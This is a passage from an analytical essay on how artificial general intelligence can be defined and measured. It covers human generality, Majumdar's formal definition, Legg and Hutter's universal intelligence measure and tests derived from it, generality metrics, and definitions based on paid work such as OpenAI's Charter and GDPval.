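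Animal abilities are better evidence, because animals do kinds of task that people barely attempt. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which bats use to find their way in the dark. Some blind people also learn to judge distances by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, though much less precisely than bats, so the difference is partly one of degree. Other human limits are firmer. No amount of practice would let someone repeat a million digits after hearing them once.

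Moravec's paradox mainly shows that people are poor judges of which tasks are hard. A chess champion seems more impressive than a toddler crossing a cluttered room, but engineers found the toddler's feat harder to reproduce. This is a problem for any definition of AGI that relies mostly on exams and puzzles. The paradox does not show that human ability is narrow, because people can be better at some tasks than others and still be capable of a broad range of them.

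Goldfeder and colleagues also object that the usual case for human generality is circular, and this is harder to answer. When people list tasks to test how general humans are, they naturally think of things humans do, and then find that humans can do them. A fair test would need a list from some other source. In a related point, Majumdar describes human competence as an adaptation to one narrow range of ecological and cultural tasks, outside which people fail at things that are trivial for a machine, such as large-scale arithmetic.

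### General or universal

LeCun had put the case more bluntly in December 2025, on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that the term really means human-level intelligence and that people's sense of their own generality is "simply an illusion". Hassabis replied on X, accusing LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence, and also made an argument about what brains can learn.

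Hassabis claimed that the architecture of a general system could learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described both the human brain and foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt to many uses, as "approximate Turing Machines". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning, and he did not claim that people have universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment.

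A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that follows a fixed table of instructions and reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. It can carry out any calculation that any computer can. A system that can imitate every Turing machine is called Turing-complete.

Turing-completeness is a very low bar for general intelligence, since a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would meet it. Such a machine can run any program that someone gives it, but Hassabis was talking about learning, which means finding the right program from data.

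No single computable learner can learn literally everything computable. Suppose a learner watches a sequence of zeros and ones and predicts each next digit. For any such learner, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of its prediction. The sequence is computable, because running the learner and flipping each prediction generates it, but the learner gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. Hassabis could answer that he was describing an architecture, and that a second learner with the same design but different training could predict this sequence. That is fair, but "anything computable" would then describe what all possible learners of that design could learn between them, and no single mind could learn it all.

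Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they have not confused the two ideas, because they think people are neither universally intelligent nor able to adapt to any computable task. They doubt that the brain is even approximately Turing-complete. Even if it is, they say, finite time, memory and attention limit people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

The sliver is tiny. Twenty yes/no features give about a million inputs, and the number of possible yes/no rules about those inputs has more than 315,000 digits. But this count has the same weakness as the No Free Lunch theorem, because almost all of those rules have no pattern and nobody loses anything by failing to learn them.

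The point about time is more persuasive. With enough paper, someone could follow a chess program's instructions by hand and play as well as the program. But if the program examines a million positions per second and the person needs a minute for each, one second of the program's work would take the person nearly two years. A full game would take several lifetimes, so people don't have this ability in any useful sense.

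Hassabis had another argument, which doesn't depend on unlimited time. He granted that Carlsen does not play perfectly, but found it "amazing that humans could have invented chess in the first place", along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Chess is weak evidence of generality, because people naturally designed a game that suits human minds. Aircraft are better evidence, because people did not design the laws of aerodynamics and their ancestors did not survive by understanding them. People mastered these laws anyway, which suggests that human ability extends well beyond the tasks that shaped it, although it doesn't show how far.

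Despite the tone of their exchange, LeCun and Hassabis both accept that people play chess worse than machines and that finite systems specialise. Much of their disagreement is over how much time and memory to allow a mind when judging what it can learn.

### Majumdar's formal definition

Majumdar offers a notation in which anyone who calls a system an AGI has to state such allowances. In his January 2026 preprint, which he wrote alone, the statement that a system $A$ is an AGI takes the form

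$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B).$$

The four symbols after the bar stand for the family of tasks $\mathcal{T}$, the task distribution $\mu$, the measure of performance $\Pi$ and the resource budget $B$. On his account, such a claim must specify all four before it can be true or false.

The system then has to meet nine conditions. The most basic is breadth:

$$P_{\tau\sim\mu}\big(\Pi(\tau,A;B)\ge\theta\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

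This means that if a tester draws a task $\tau$ at random according to the weights, the system must reach the score $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\theta$ at 70 points and $\delta$ at 10%, it must score at least 70 on tasks that make up at least 90% of the weight. The other conditions require it to improve with practice on a task, do better on new tasks because of earlier ones, combine tasks it can already do, cope with small changes to a task, pursue goals, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success and respect constraints.

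In this notation, Hassabis's claim sets no limit on $B$, while Goldfeder and colleagues limit $B$ to what a person has in practice. The No Free Lunch theorem applies when $\mu$ is the same for every possible rule. People can be general under one of these choices and not under another without contradiction.

Majumdar concludes that predicting when AGI will arrive is a "category error" unless the forecaster specifies the tasks and the method of evaluation. That criticism seems right for forecasts that give only a date, but forecasters can easily fix the problem by naming a test and a pass mark.

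His theorem on small shifts starts with a system that satisfies the breadth condition but fails at least one task somewhere in the family. He builds a new distribution by shrinking all the existing weights slightly and giving the weight this frees, $\eta$, to a task that the system fails:

$$\mu'=(1-\eta)\,\mu+\eta\cdot(\text{the failed task}).$$

The system now fails on at least a share $\eta$ of the weight, so it no longer qualifies once $\eta$ is larger than $\delta$. AGI status is therefore less fragile than his phrase "arbitrarily small" suggests, but a system can still lose it. If the tolerance is 10%, even a system with a perfect record so far stops qualifying when a task it fails comes to carry slightly more than 10% of the weight. Only mastering every task in the family would rule this out. This matters in practice because a move from exam questions to office work could easily change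 far more than a tenth of the tasks.

### What his undecidability result leaves open

Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is an AGI. The theorem concerns programs that may run forever, but his definition gives every system a budget. If the task list is finite and each task has a time limit, the question is decidable, because a tester can run the system on every task, stop it when time runs out and calculate the result. Every benchmark used so far has such a list. If the list is infinite, a tester who knows the weights can still run the tasks that carry nearly all the weight, which leaves only systems extremely close to the pass mark in doubt.

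In another theorem, he claims that no finite number of sampled tasks can identify AGI with a worst-case error below one half, which is no better than tossing a coin. His proof compares a system that never fails with one that fails on slightly more than 10% of tasks, where 10% is the tolerance. Sampling can easily tell these apart, because the second system would have a more than 99% chance of failing at least once in 50 random tasks. Comparing failure rates of 10% and 10.001% would better support his claim, since no practical sample could separate them. But the proof would then show only that borderline cases are hard to judge, as they are in any exam.

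The preprint also contains a bound that favours testing, although Majumdar presents it as a limitation. Suppose a system practises on $n$ randomly drawn tasks. The expected difference between its average score on those tasks and its true average over the whole distribution is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}},$$

where scores run from 0 to 1 and $I$ measures how much the trained system retains about the particular tasks it practised on. If $I$ is 50 and there are 10,000 practice tasks, the difference is at most 0.1, or ten points out of 100. Majumdar infers that when $I$ is small, good results in practice cannot vouch for good results elsewhere. The formula implies the opposite, since a small $I$ makes the difference small.

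His proof that no system can be robust to every change in its tasks has a plainer mistake. He counts a definition as violated whenever a change lowers the system's performance on any share of the tasks, even though the definition tolerates some failures. If the definition allows a drop on 5% of tasks and rewording the questions lowers performance on 1%, the system still qualifies.

None of these mistakes affects his main point that a claim to generality needs a stated range of tasks and a budget. That point rests on a two-line argument that anyone can check. However, the theorems about what nobody can certify are a poor basis for his further claim that plans for AI systems to improve themselves repeatedly are "ill-posed" if each system has to verify its own generality. A system could test its successor on a large sample of tasks and accept a small risk of error, as engineers do with aircraft.

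### Generality as a matter of degree

If generality depends on a range of tasks, we can ask how general people are across a given range, and whether something else is more general. We don't have to choose between calling people general and calling them specialists.

*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) gives a way to compare two systems without weighting tasks. System A is more adaptable than system B if it can complete every task that B can, and others besides. A person who can cook, translate and play chess is more adaptable than a program that can only play chess at the same level. The comparison is hard to dispute where it applies, but it often doesn't apply. People can do many things that bats can't, but bats can catch moths in the dark by echolocation, so the rule doesn't rank either species above the other.

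Weights allow a tester to rank any two systems. Majumdar suggests two graded measures for this, separate from his yes-or-no definition. One is the average score over the task distribution, and the other is the score that a system reaches on all but a stated share of the tasks. Suppose one system scores 95 on nine of ten equally weighted tasks and 0 on the last, while another scores 70 on all ten. The first has the higher average, 85.5 against 70. It also scores higher, 95 against 70, if the tester ignores each system's worst 10%. If the tester ignores only the worst 5%, the failed task still counts, so the first system scores 0 against the second's 70.

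Treating generality as a matter of degree weakens the premise that human ability is not general. The premise is true if it means that people cannot do everything, but no possible machine can do everything either, so this gives no special reason to reject definitions based on people. Showing that people are narrow would require comparing them with something broader over a stated range of tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues mostly offer specialists that beat people at one thing.

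Bennett sets the bar for AGI at a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, so his threshold still depends on human ability. He also argues that it is pointless to ascribe such abilities to software alone, because success depends on the hardware that runs it and the surroundings in which it acts. The same program may be able to fetch a cup of coffee when it controls a robot but not when it runs on a server. A comparison between a person and an AI model therefore has to specify the model's body and tools as well as the tasks.

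## Measures of intelligence that make no reference to humans

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, unlike Bennett, tried to define intelligence without comparing it with anything human. Other researchers have since tried to turn their definition into a test. A usable test of this kind would be a counterexample to the dilemma.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this definition into a formula. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action. The reward is a number showing how well the agent is doing.

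Legg and Hutter give an example in which someone tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The agent then observes how the coins landed and wins a dollar if it guessed correctly. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test can take this form.

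They add up an agent's results across all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\Upsilon(\pi)$ | The universal intelligence of agent $\pi$ |
| $E$ | All environments that a computer program can produce and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| $\mu$ | One of these environments |
| $V_\mu^\pi$ | The total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$ |
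| $K(\mu)$ | The Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it |
| $2^{-K(\mu)}$ | The weight of environment $\mu$, which halves with every extra bit |

The limit on total reward determines how the measure compares fast and slow learners. For example, one agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores, then earns 1.0 per round. The first leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to about 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter could have added a parameter for how much early rewards count, but they wanted a single measure without adjustable settings. Because total reward is limited to 1, each environment has its own built-in balance between early and late rewards.

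The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them by repeating one instruction. A trillion random digits have no such pattern, so the shortest program is about as long as the string itself. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, so anyone who uses the formula has to choose a reference machine, a universal computer with its own programming language.

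Legg and Hutter must weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter give more weight to environments where simple patterns hold so that agents that expect such patterns do better on average.

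*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. The objection is reasonable because someone can prefer simple explanations without thinking that success on simple problems matters more. For example, the patients who most need a clever doctor usually have complicated illnesses.

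The formula favours breadth over peak performance. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that keeps a table of which action has produced the most reward after each observation. They rank AIXI highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No one can build AIXI, because it needs the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, which cannot be computed.

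### Why no one can compute the score

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could do so. A programmer could put it inside a program of perhaps 11,000 bits that checks all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. But because the 11,000-bit program prints that string, the string's complexity can be at most 11,000 bits, which is a contradiction.

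Running every candidate program does not reliably find the shortest one, because some candidates never stop and, because of the halting problem, there is no general way to identify them. A researcher who finds a 500-bit program for an environment knows that its complexity is at most 500 bits, but a shorter program might exist. Researchers can therefore improve their estimates without knowing how close they are to the true value.

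### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

Suppose two agents perform differently in only two environments. Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in the first and nothing in the second, while agent B does the opposite. On one reference machine, the first environment has a complexity of 3 bits and the second 5 bits, so across these two environments A scores $2^{-3}=1/8$ and B scores $2^{-5}=1/32$. On another reference machine, whose language makes the second environment easier to describe, the complexities swap and B scores higher than A.

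| Reference machine | Complexity of first environment | Complexity of second environment | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 bits | 5 bits | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Alternative | 5 bits | 3 bits | 1/32 | 1/8 |

Agent A scores four times as high as agent B on the original machine and a quarter as high on the alternative, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter address the choice of machine by pointing out that any universal machine can run a translator for another machine's programs. Switching machines therefore adds at most the translator's length to a string's complexity. That length is the same for every string and, they say, small for reasonable machines. An extra 100 bits hardly matters when a very long string's complexity is a billion bits, but it matters much more here, because each bit halves or doubles a weight. Ten bits can change a weight by a factor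 of 1,024, and two bits were enough to reverse the ranking of A and B.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that gives no reward, ever, to an agent whose first action matches that of AIXI, which is meant to be the most intelligent agent possible. An agent that starts with any other action gets the maximum reward. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. If that weight is 99%, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

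A similar method can bring any computable agent close to the top score. The environment with the most weight penalizes every departure from what that agent would do, so even an agent that does nothing can score near the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Banning contrived machines would require a way to identify them. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but they know of no accepted test for a natural one. They describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the ranking he sought does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard, and some bad machines would still pass. In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the rigged machine can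 need as few as ten extra bits to run the original machine's programs. The translator in the other direction gets longer as the favoured behaviour gets more complex, so a machine rigged to favour doing nothing would need only a short one.

These are worst cases, and nobody would choose a machine that puts 99% of the weight on one trap. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, also argue that a very powerful agent would score well on any machine if it could first practise on sample environments. Practice would help with the trap, since the agent could learn that its usual first move was fatal. They accept that the choice of machine matters more for weaker agents, which include every agent anyone can build. Leike and Hutter's proofs show that mathematics alone doesn't determine the score, but how much scores would differ between two sensible machines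 has to be tested.

Bennett objects to judging software apart from its hardware, and he extends this objection by arguing that software has no complexity of its own to measure. He says Chollet's measure has the same weakness because it also uses Kolmogorov complexity.

### From the formula to a test

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed a test for any person, animal or machine, at any level of ability and any speed. The test is "anytime" because the examiner can stop it at any point and still get an approximate score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

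Hernández-Orallo and Dowe changed Legg and Hutter's approach by giving complex environments more weight and adjusting the choice of environments to the agent's level, much as some computerised exams set a harder question after a correct answer. They also took account of how quickly an agent acts, and required a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. Leonid Levin's well-known measure adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Once someone finds a program with a total of 40, any program with a lower total must be shorter than 40 bits and finish in fewer than $2^{40}$ steps, so the search is finite, though often very long.

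Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also restricted the environments. Each one must respond immediately, distinguish between agents and be balanced in its expected score. A set of environments that Hernández-Orallo designed for such tests also excludes any in which an agent can get stuck with good or bad rewards whatever it does next. That rules out the traps that Leike and Hutter later used. But some mistakes in real life are permanent, such as driving off a cliff, and a test that excludes such mistakes can't show whether an agent is cautious enough to avoid them.

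Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. They generate environments by writing random programs one bit at a time. A particular 3-bit program then comes up one time in eight and a 5-bit program one time in 32, so simple environments automatically appear more often. The estimated score is just the average reward over $N$ sampled programs $p_i$:

$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V_{p_i}^{\pi}$$

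Here $\hat V_{p_i}^{\pi}$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ earned in one trial. No one needs to calculate Kolmogorov complexity, which can take a great deal of computation. In an earlier test by Hernández-Orallo and a colleague, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion others.

Their reference machine used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, plus a ninth they added for randomness. They dealt with the halting problem by discarding any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a round, and about 90% of programs finished in time. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

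Legg and Veness tested six kinds of learning program, most of them on 10,000 samples. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the programs ranked in the order they expected, from random action at the bottom to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, at the top. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter trials because it learned slowly. The choice of trial length can therefore also change the ranking, which reopens the question about fast and slow learners that the limit on total reward was supposed to settle.

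The results changed little when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the machine's tape or the order in which it gave rewards and observations. But all of these machines were variations on BF. They expect a language built around lists to favour agents that handle lists well, and one built around logical rules to favour agents that reason with rules. They call their experiment a single data point and say the choice of machine is perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure.

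*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes a different objection to the formula, which is that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. This probably overstates the problem, because the number of environments grows quickly with complexity, so complex environments can still matter together even though each has a tiny weight. Almost 40% of the programs in Legg and Veness's sample had ten symbols or fewer, and a significant share had 20 or more. This is only indirect evidence, since a long program may produce an environment that a much shorter one could also produce.

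### Twenty people against a simple algorithm

Humans can still take a test that makes no reference to them. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The people were doctoral students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

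Each of the seven exercises took place on a board with three to nine linked squares. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the board in a repeating pattern and left positive or negative rewards on the squares they visited. The player could see the whole board but did not know which character was which, and had to work this out while looking for squares with positive rewards. Each exercise lasted between 20 and 80 moves. The researchers expected a person to take about 20 minutes to complete all 350 moves. They used neutral symbols for the characters because people could have recognized Evil from a symbol such as a skull.

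| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward (possible range −1 to 1, random play expects 0) | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity of the pattern | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The difference in average reward was not statistically significant (p = 0.51), but with so few people, this doesn't show that the two were equally good. The published test statistic implies a margin of error of about 0.07, so either side could have a modest real advantage. Both did worse as the patterns became more complex, which suggests that the exercises got harder as the theory predicts.

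Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, let alone as intelligent as university staff, so they concluded that the test was not general enough. They also acknowledged that some features of the experiment helped the algorithm. They had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations on similar boards, with 1,000 sessions for each, and had simplified the environments so that Good and Evil never reacted to the player.

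But they mostly blamed the weighting of environments. Favouring simple programs produces many environments with very simple patterns, and they argued that it makes rich interaction impossible even in the complex ones. They wanted more environments in which agents can build on what they already know, deal with others and face a world that reacts to them. Legg and Veness also blamed the environments, but they suspected that the boards had the kind of simple random pattern that suits algorithms better than people. They also objected that the researchers had not drawn the boards from a universal programming language.

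The researchers rejected the test because they were already confident that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, not because any result within the experiment showed that it was wrong. The tasks and scoring did not depend on human ability, but the researchers used it as the standard for judging the test's construct validity, meaning whether it measured intelligence.

Checking a new measure against human judgement is a sensible way to begin. The maker of an early thermometer could check it only by touch, but that was enough to reject one that gave a higher reading for ice than for boiling water. People later came to trust thermometers over their own hands because different designs agreed with one another and with the physics of heat. Tests of universal intelligence don't yet have that kind of independent support. If researchers keep changing the environments until people score highest,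 the test will depend on human ability after all.

### Generality as a separate measure

Universal intelligence combines how many kinds of thing an agent can do with how well it does them. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* measures the two separately (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021). Any agent with limited resources will fail once tasks get hard enough, so the paper defines generality as succeeding comprehensively at tasks up to some level of difficulty. Capability depends on how difficult the tasks can get before the agent fails. Neither measure requires comparing an agent with a population, as an IQ score does.

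*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) gives an earlier version, which uses how much an agent's results vary among tasks of the same difficulty. For example, two agents might attempt 40 tasks, ten at each of four difficulty levels. The first solves every task at the two easiest levels and none at the others. The second solves only the tasks that involve words, which are half the tasks at every level. Both solve 20 tasks, so their averages are the same.

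The first agent's results don't vary within a level, so its standard deviation is 0 at every level and its generality is infinite. The second agent's standard deviation is 0.5 at every level, the largest possible when tasks are scored 0 or 1. This fits the usual idea of a specialist, whose success depends more on the type of task than on its difficulty.

An agent can be general in this sense without being very capable. In the 2018 paper's example, an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and one that is perfect up to difficulty 2 both have infinite generality. An agent that failed every task would also show no variation, so a generality score means little without a measure of capability.

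The method also needs a measure of each task's difficulty. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes this point about item response theory, the statistical approach behind this work, which models success as depending on both the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Difficulty could mean the share of people who fail a task or the amount of computation needed to solve it. The choice greatly affects the measured ability of, for example, a calculator that can only do arithmetic.

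| Task | Calculator's result | Difficulty for people | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 and 4 | Success | Low | Low |
| Multiply two ten-digit numbers | Success | High | Low |
| Recognise a cup in a photograph | Failure | Low | High |
| Diagnose a disease from an X-ray | Failure | High | High |

On the human scale, the calculator succeeds at one easy task and one hard task and fails at the other two, so its generality is the lowest possible. On the computational scale, it succeeds at both easy tasks and fails at both hard ones, so its generality is infinite. Using the human scale would bring human ability back into the measure. Using the computational scale would avoid this, but estimating the least computation a task requires raises many of the same problems as estimating Kolmogorov complexity.

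In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) want to measure the generality of language models directly instead of testing for "intelligence". They show that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, don't necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. They also argue that an average score isn't enough, because two models can have the same average even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest ones.

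Their formula has a serious flaw, though. They measure how widely a model's successes spread along the difficulty scale, and define generality as 1 divided by that spread. If an agent succeeds at everything up to difficulty $H$ and fails at everything beyond it, their formula gives

$$S^2=\int_0^H\left(h-\frac{H}{2}\right)^2dh=\frac{H^3}{12},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{1}{S},$$

where $h$ is difficulty, $S$ is the spread and $\Gamma$ is generality. The agent that is perfect up to difficulty 2 gets a generality of about 1.22, and the one that is perfect up to difficulty 5 gets about 0.31. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, but the formula rates it only a quarter as general. A model would lose generality simply by learning to solve harder tasks. The 2018 version avoids this because it compares results only within each level.

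Dhar and colleagues claim their approach needs no fixed list of tasks, only a "diverse and representative sample" at the time of testing. But the tester still has to choose the distribution of tasks that the sample represents.

### What remains of the dilemma

Universal intelligence is unmeasurable in the first of the three senses distinguished earlier, because no program can calculate the weights exactly. The infinite number of environments is less of an obstacle, since Legg and Veness can sample them. The choice of reference machine is a more basic problem than uncomputability. Even if the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment were known, each reference machine would produce different scores, and there is no agreed way to choose a machine. The approximations are measurable in the ordinary sense, as long as the tester states the reference machine, the time limits and the length of the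 trials.

People make all these choices, but that doesn't make human ability the standard. Legg and Veness chose BF because it is easy to generate random programs in it, a reason unrelated to what people are good at. Their measure is therefore a counterexample to the claim that current definitions all select tasks by reference to human ability. It is a weaker counterexample to the whole dilemma, because a ranking of six learning programs on random BF environments is little evidence that the score measures intelligence.

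Legg and Veness also suggest that a future reference machine could be less arbitrary if it resembled the real world, so that each challenge appeared in the test about as often as it does in life. That machine would have to be far more complex, and someone would still have to choose whose environment it should resemble, since a fish, a farmer and a trading program face very different challenges.

These measures can rank one agent above another, but they can't establish that an agent has reached AGI unless someone adds a threshold, and the easiest threshold to explain is a person's score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale of generality for AI agents, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), also uses humans as its reference. Its top level is a system that can perform "the entire suite of human cognitive tasks". In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society lists the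 anytime test among the existing proposals but states that there is still no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

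## Definitions based on paid work

A test of general ability needs a list of tasks, weights for them and someone to judge the results, and the labour market already has all three. Employers describe the jobs they want done, pay more for some than for others, and stop paying people who do them badly. Definitions based on paid work therefore look much easier to apply than a definition that sums performance over all computable environments.

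The best-known definition based on paid work is in OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Each phrase has at least two reasonable readings, and the same system can meet the definition under one reading but not another.

### The Charter phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" could mean able to finish an assigned task without help. A bookkeeping program that closes a firm's monthly accounts overnight would then qualify, even if someone has to start it and resolve the items it flags. The phrase could also mean able to hold a job. The program would not qualify in that sense, because it doesn't do other parts of a bookkeeper's job, such as noticing that a customer has stopped paying, deciding whether to chase the debt or wait, and handling the consequences over the following months.

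"Outperform humans" could mean producing higher-quality work or offering better value. Suppose a translation system produces slightly clumsier text than a professional translator at a hundredth of the price. Linguists would prefer the translator's version, but a company with 10,000 pages of manuals to translate would buy the machine's. The result also depends on which people the system is compared with, and the Charter does not specify them.

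Whether a system can do "most" work depends on whether the unit counted is the task or the whole job. If a system can do four fifths of the tasks in every occupation but always needs a person for the rest, it can do most work counted by task but none counted by job.

"Economically valuable work" might mean only paid work, or it might include the cooking, cleaning and childcare that people do at home without pay. This unpaid work has economic value, since a family that stops doing it has to hire someone. A system without a body could conceivably do more than half of all paid work in an economy dominated by office work, but reaching half would be much harder if housework counted.

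The Charter refers to "systems", in the plural, so its definition can be read as not requiring any single system to be general. On that reading, a thousand programs that each excel at one occupation and can do nothing else would qualify if together they outperformed people at most work.

### Nilsson's list of jobs

Nilsson's 2005 standard, which he called the employment test, is more concrete. In his lecture slides, he lists it alongside the Turing test as a way to find out whether a computer is intelligent, and names occupations including meeting and convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

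Naming the jobs removes some of the vagueness in the Charter. Physical work counts, because a cleaner has to move around a room. A system has to do each job in full, so it can't pass by doing only the easy parts. The obvious way to test a machine is to give it a trial period and see whether the employer wants to keep it.

In *What is AGI?* (2013), MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, compares the employment test with other operational definitions. One is Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", which requires a robot to enrol at a university, attend classes as other students do and earn a degree. MIRI considers Nilsson's test even more demanding. That seems right if the machine has to do all the jobs, since a degree in accounting wouldn't prepare it to clean hotel rooms. But Nilsson's wording also uses "most", so it still doesn't set a pass mark. A short list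 of jobs also encourages developers to train for exactly those jobs.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a definition that is more specific than the Charter's and sets a pass mark. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. When AI can pass for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs, Mann would call it "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI. The secrecy requirement is odd because an agent would have to hide some of its ability, as a machine does in the Turing test. If it finished a week's report in two minutes, the employer would realise it was an AI.

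### Why the task list never closes

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the Charter's definition as impossible to assess, because a tester would have to measure performance on a set of tasks that keeps growing.

New kinds of work keep appearing, such as running a company's social media accounts, which nobody did for a living in 1990. Existing jobs change as well, partly because of automation itself. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* observes that a new technology often transforms a whole process rather than simply doing what people did before. With online booking, for example, customers search for flights themselves, and the remaining travel agents spend more of their time on complicated trips. A task-by-task comparison of a booking site with a travel agent of 1990 would miss most of this change.

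Whether an AI system does "most" paid work can depend on how tasks are weighted. Suppose an economy spends $100 in wages on ten types of task, each performed equally often. An AI system can do six of the ten, but these are low-paid and account for only $30. The system can do 60% of the work by number of tasks but 30% by wages, so it passes a test that requires "most" work only under the first weighting.

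Suppose employers start using the system and the price of those six tasks falls by 90%, while people keep buying the same amount of everything. Spending on the six tasks drops from $30 to $3. The system later learns two of the remaining tasks, worth $35 together, and their price then falls by 90% too.

| Stage | Share of tasks the system can do | Spending on those tasks | Spending on the other tasks | Share by value |
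|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | $30 | $70 | 30% |
| First price fall | 60% | $3 | $70 | 4% |
| System learns two more tasks | 80% | $38 | $35 | 52% |
| Second price fall | 80% | $6.50 | $35 | 16% |

The system's score falls from 30% to 4%, rises above 50% and then falls to 16%, even though the system never gets worse at anything. The effect is even stronger if the weights are strictly wages, because a fully automated task pays no wages and so has no weight. Weighting by current wages then counts only the tasks that machines can't yet do.

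The fall would be smaller if people bought more of the cheaper service, but they would have to buy ten times as much to keep spending on the first six tasks at $30.

Statisticians usually deal with this by freezing the weights at a chosen date. With the original prices, the system scores 30% at first and 65% after it learns the two extra tasks, and price cuts make no difference. A tester can therefore assess the definition for the work of a particular year, so the charge that nobody can assess it is too strong. However, a frozen list goes out of date. A list from 1900 would give a large share of its weight to farm labour, so a modern combine harvester would score well on it.

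### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from 2025 come closest to measuring what the Charter describes. One is GDPval, which OpenAI published in September. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, chosen because they account for a lot of wages and consist mainly of work on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and produced their own answers. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professional's answer with the model's, without knowing which was which.

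In the first results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The experts judged its work as good as or better than the professional's in just under 48% of comparisons.

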